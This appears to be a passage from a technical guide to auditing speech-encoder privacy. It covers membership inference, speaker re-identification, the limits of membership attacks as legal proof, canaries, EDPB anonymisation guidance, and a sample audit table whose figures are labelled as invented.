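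| Encoder | Speaker | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| PANNs | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| AST | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| YAMNet | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Guessing | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Picking one of five voices is much easier than finding one among thousands, and five people are too few for precise figures. The gender test split clips rather than people between training and testing, so its classifier could have succeeded by recognising individual voices.

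In *InfoShield*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect depression in interviews with 118 Italian speakers, and tested them on speakers left out of training. An attacker using a model's internal representations predicted gender correctly 77.8% of the time and age group, out of three, 43.9% of the time.

Differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 8$ lowered the gender accuracy only to 74.4%. It also lowered the model's F1 score for depression, which combines precision and recall, from 0.834 to 0.707. This weak protection is expected because differential privacy limits what someone can learn from a model about its training data, not what they can learn about a new voice.

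Wu and colleagues' own method penalises representations that contain information about the spoken words, which they expect to remove related clues to gender and age. It reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to 55.5%, with an F1 score of 0.784. But that accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across test groups, and a different attack might recover more information.

### Similar error rates, different risks

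Researchers who study voice anonymisation, which alters recordings to hide the speaker, usually measure privacy with the *equal error rate* (EER). An attacker's system compares recordings and decides whether they come from the same person. A strict threshold misses many true matches, while a loose one accepts many false ones. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where

$$1 - \text{TPR} = \text{FPR}.$$

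Here the TPR is the share of true matches that the system accepts, and the FPR is the share of false matches it accepts. Guessing gives an EER of 50%, so a higher EER suggests better privacy.

Like the AUC, the EER can hide a small number of confident identifications. Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) showed this in *VoxGuard* with an attacker who could run the same anonymisation system and had adapted a speaker-recognition encoder to its output. The attacker compared one anonymised recording with 30 or 200 anonymised recordings of a known person, either by averaging the known person's embeddings first or by using only the closest match.

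| Known recordings | Comparison | EER | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Average | 36.3% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 30 | Closest match | 35.1% | 19.3% | 18.8% |
| 200 | Average | 36.5% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 200 | Closest match | 20.8% | 58.7% | 52.8% |

With 30 recordings, the two attacks had almost the same EER. But at an FPR of 0.01%, the closest-match attack found about 100 times as many true matches as the other. That FPR allows only five false matches among the test's 50,000 pairs of different speakers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

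The closest-match attack also found nearly as many matches at the lower FPR as at the higher one. Some recordings may therefore have been nearly identical to a known recording. If such pairs came from the same session, the attack may have matched the session as well as the voice.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues call this membership inference, although it is a test of speaker recognition. They also recovered gender and accent almost perfectly from anonymised speech, but they had chosen the replacement voices by these traits, which may have made the traits easier to recover.

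The EER also depends on which speaker-recognition system the attacker uses. In June 2026, Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues, in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, tested a measure that works directly on embeddings and needs no threshold. For each recording, it ranks $N$ known speakers by similarity and notes the position of the true one. If the true speaker is in position $j$ with probability $\gamma_j$, that position discloses

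$$\log_2 (N\gamma_j)$$

bits of information about who is speaking. Suppose the clinic tests 200 unseen volunteers and the right person comes first 60% of the time (an invented result). First place then discloses $\log_2 120 \approx 6.9$ bits, out of the 7.6 needed to pick one person from 200.

Chandra and colleagues tested seven anonymisation systems with two kinds of embeddings. For six of the systems, the true speaker ranked first more often with embeddings designed to capture rhythm, accent and speaking style than with ordinary speaker embeddings. An auditor who uses only one kind of embedding could therefore miss much of the leak.

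### How the number of candidates changes the risk

Identification becomes less reliable as the attacker considers more people. *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets* (Wiepert, Malin and colleagues, 2024), a Mayo Clinic study, simulated an attacker who collects named voices from the web and compares them with the unnamed voices in a shared dataset. The study used celebrity interviews, and only five people were in both groups.

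The attack produced 0.02 false matches for every true one at 100,000 comparisons and 1.41 at 6 million, where fewer than half of its matches were correct. False matches increased by about one for every 2.5 million comparisons, while the number of true matches available stayed at five.

This is reassuring only if the attacker knows little about who is in the dataset. When everyone in the shared dataset was also among the named voices, the attack made fewer than one false match for every 100 true ones, even at 6 million comparisons. An attacker can also narrow the search by sex. If half the people in the dataset and half of the named voices are women, looking only for men reduces 6 million comparisons to 1.5 million. If a participant says publicly that they took part, the attacker has only one named voice to compare.

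The outsider who suspects that a celebrity used the invented clinic also has only one voice to compare. If the clinic releases embeddings of its 4,000 recordings, the outsider must make 4,000 comparisons. At the false-match rate from the celebrity interviews, about one in 600 such searches would produce a false match.

Clinical recordings may be harder to match. Wiepert and colleagues also tested recordings of Mayo Clinic patients, most of whom had speech disorders. Comparing sentences with sentences gave 0.54 false matches per true match after only 27,500 comparisons, although with a looser threshold. The ratio also depended on the type of speech. Comparing a sustained "aaah" with sentences gave 98.5 false matches per true match, while comparing it with other sustained vowels gave 0.39.

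### Which test each release needs

The right tests depend on what the clinic releases and who receives it, and a release may need more than one.

| Release | What could leak | Test needed |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the encoder, through an interface or its weights | Which recordings or people it trained on | Recording-level and speaker-level membership tests, using the loss if the attacker can compute it |
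| Embeddings without names | Whose voices they represent | Match them with other recordings of the same people, among a realistic number of other candidates |
| Embeddings for another company to analyse | Gender, age, accent or illness | Train classifiers for these traits on some people and test them on others |
| A classifier built on the encoder | Members of the encoder's or the classifier's training data | Membership tests using the classifier's outputs |
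| Anonymised recordings | The speaker and their traits | Identification and trait tests by an attacker who has adapted to the anonymisation |

### Membership attacks as proof

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes two uses of membership inference. A model's owner can attack the model before release to measure its privacy, or someone else can use an attack to claim that the model trained on a particular record. The second use needs stronger evidence because the owner may deny the claim.

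Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that these attacks cannot prove that a commercial model was trained on particular data. Suppose a patient accuses a company of training its encoder on a private recording because the encoder gives that recording a high membership score. A judge needs to know the false-positive rate, which is how often an encoder trained in the same way, but without the recording, would give it such a high score. To measure this rate, the patient would have to train many such encoders, which would require the company's data, methods and computing power.

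The patient could instead score recordings that the company cannot have used. But this measures how one encoder scores many recordings, rather than how the disputed recording would score across many encoders. Zhang and colleagues show that the two can differ widely. Suppose that half of all encoders trained without the patient's recording would still score it above the threshold, while every other unseen recording always scores below the threshold. The test on other recordings would give a false-positive rate of zero, but the true false-positive rate for the patient's recording would be 50%.

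Recordings made after the company finished collecting data may also sound different from earlier ones. Comparing recordings made just before and just after that date reduces the difference but doesn't help with older recordings. The company may have stopped collecting from a particular source much earlier, in which case neither group of recordings from that source contains members.

Even unpublished versions of the same work can be a misleading comparison, because publication can affect other training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list. A language model that never trained on her books would still assign that name a higher probability in the text than the rejected ones, because its other training data mentioned Harry Potter.

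Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. The accused company could therefore discredit the patient's evidence by showing that the attack also flags similar recordings it never used. Rezaei and Liu conclude that attacks can identify a group of similar records that a model has memorised, but cannot reliably tell which of those records the model trained on.

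### Random canaries as a valid comparison

Zhang and colleagues accept that canaries can provide proof if the data owner chooses them at random before publication. Suppose another clinic plans to publish recordings and wants to know whether companies train on them. It creates a set $\mathcal{X}$ of 1,000 short tone sequences, picks one at random, adds it to the published recordings and keeps the others secret. Later, it ranks all 1,000 sequences by their membership scores under a company's encoder and claims a match if the published sequence is among the top $k$.

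If the encoder did not train on the published sequence, the random choice had no effect on the encoder. Each of the 1,000 sequences was equally likely to be the published one, and at most $k$ of them can be in the top $k$. Therefore

$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

If the clinic accepts only first place, the false-positive rate is at most 0.1%. No one has to retrain the company's encoder or know what else it trained on. The sequence must be meaningless so that publishing it does not influence other recordings in the company's training data.

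This method cannot help people whose recordings were made public without a canary. A failed test proves little, because the company may have cut out the tones or the encoder may not have memorised them. Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof: hidden statistical patterns (watermarks) in the published data, and long passages of training data that the model reproduces. Reproduction is useful mainly for models that generate text or speech, rather than for encoders.

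The invented clinic can make the comparison that an outsider cannot, because it assigned membership at random and can retrain its own encoder. Its permutation test can therefore provide valid evidence that the encoder leaks.

Evidence about a single patient is weaker. On average, 32 of the clinic's 64 shadow encoders were trained without a given patient. If the target was also trained without that patient, its score for the patient would exceed all 32 shadow scores in only one of 33 cases. But among the 200 volunteers who were not in the target's training data, about six would have scores this high by chance.

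### When European law treats a model as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous information. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent use of the GDPR across countries, published *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The opinion explains when a trained model counts as anonymous and concludes that not every model trained on personal data does.

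A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about any person in its training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries. Assessing either likelihood requires considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

The opinion lists membership inference among the attacks that developers might test. It warns that passing such tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tried. A public model may need more testing than one that only employees can use, and regulators should also consider direct access to the model. The clinic therefore cannot rely only on tests through its interface and should also consider what would happen if the weights leaked.

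The opinion cites Zhang and colleagues among its sources on inference, but their objection matters less here than in a patient's lawsuit, because the developer has to demonstrate anonymity and can often retrain the model or hold back data at random.

In July 2026, the EDPB published more general draft guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). It accepted comments until 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). The final version will replace an opinion from 2014 (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026).

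According to the draft, membership can itself be personal information. In its example, someone analyses a supposedly anonymous dataset and infers that Alex was in the original data, and therefore belongs to a rowing club. To check whether an inference depends on a person's data, the EDPB suggests comparing results produced with and without that person's records, which is the same comparison that shadow encoders are used to make.

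Learning general patterns does not make a model less anonymous. If a bank uses old loan data to predict that a new applicant will not repay, the old data does not become personal data about the applicant. Similarly, an encoder's ability to reveal a new caller's accent does not show that the encoder contains personal data about that caller, although the caller's embedding may be personal data.

An attack can succeed under the draft even if it works against only one person, but the attacker must be confident enough in the result to treat that person differently. In one example, an attacker infers many salaries and gets one right, but cannot tell which. The EDPB does not count this as an effective attack. The TPR at a low FPR, combined with a realistic prior, is therefore closer to the legal question than the AUC.

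Sidley explains that the same dataset can be anonymous for one organisation and personal data for another. Both EDPB documents describe the acceptable likelihood of identification as "insignificant" and set no limit on the AUC. A recording-level AUC of 0.62 would count against the clinic's claim that its encoder is anonymous, but an AUC of 0.5 would not prove it.

### What the audit report should state

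In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB asks regulators to look for records of which attackers the developer considered, who tested the model, when and how they tested it, and what they found. A membership audit also needs enough detail for readers to interpret the AUC. This table lists the main items for the clinic, with invented results.

| Item | Entry for the clinic |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 1 of the encoder, fine-tuned from a public base checkpoint on 1,000 recordings |
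| Auditor and date | An independent auditor, November 2026 |
| Definition of a member | A recording used in fine-tuning, or a person with at least one such recording |
| Attacker's access | Frame embeddings from the interface, the recordings to test, the base checkpoint and the training recipe |
| Recording-level groups | 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from the same 200 people |
| Speaker-level groups | 200 members and 200 non-members, with five recordings of each person that the encoder did not train on |
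| Assignment | Random, before training and after removal of duplicates |
| Attack | Similarities between embeddings, with an attack model trained on four shadow encoders |
| Check for other differences | AUC of 0.51 for the blind baseline and 0.50 for the attack on the base checkpoint |
| Check that the attack works | Recording-level AUC of 0.66 on a held-out shadow encoder; speaker-level AUC of 0.90 on a deliberately overfitted encoder |
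| Recording-level AUC | 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.64, resampling whole speakers) |
| Speaker-level AUC | 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.60) |
| Confident identifications | 30 of 1,000 member recordings and 10 of 1,000 non-member recordings; 3 of 200 member speakers and 2 of 200 non-member speakers |
| Precision for recordings | 75% if half of the candidates are members; 3% if one in 100 is |
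| Unusual recordings | In a copy of the encoder, the attack flagged 12 of 100 canaries used in training and 1 of 100 left out |
| Identification of unseen speakers | The right person ranked first among 200 in 60% of tests |
| Traits of unseen speakers | Gender predicted correctly 95% of the time; accent and illness not tested |
| Mathematical guarantee | None |
| Not covered | Attackers with the weights; people in the base checkpoint's training data |
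| Finding | The encoder leaks which recordings it trained on. The audit did not show that the speaker-level AUC is below the clinic's limit of 0.55 |
| Next audit | After retraining, wider access or publication of a stronger attack |
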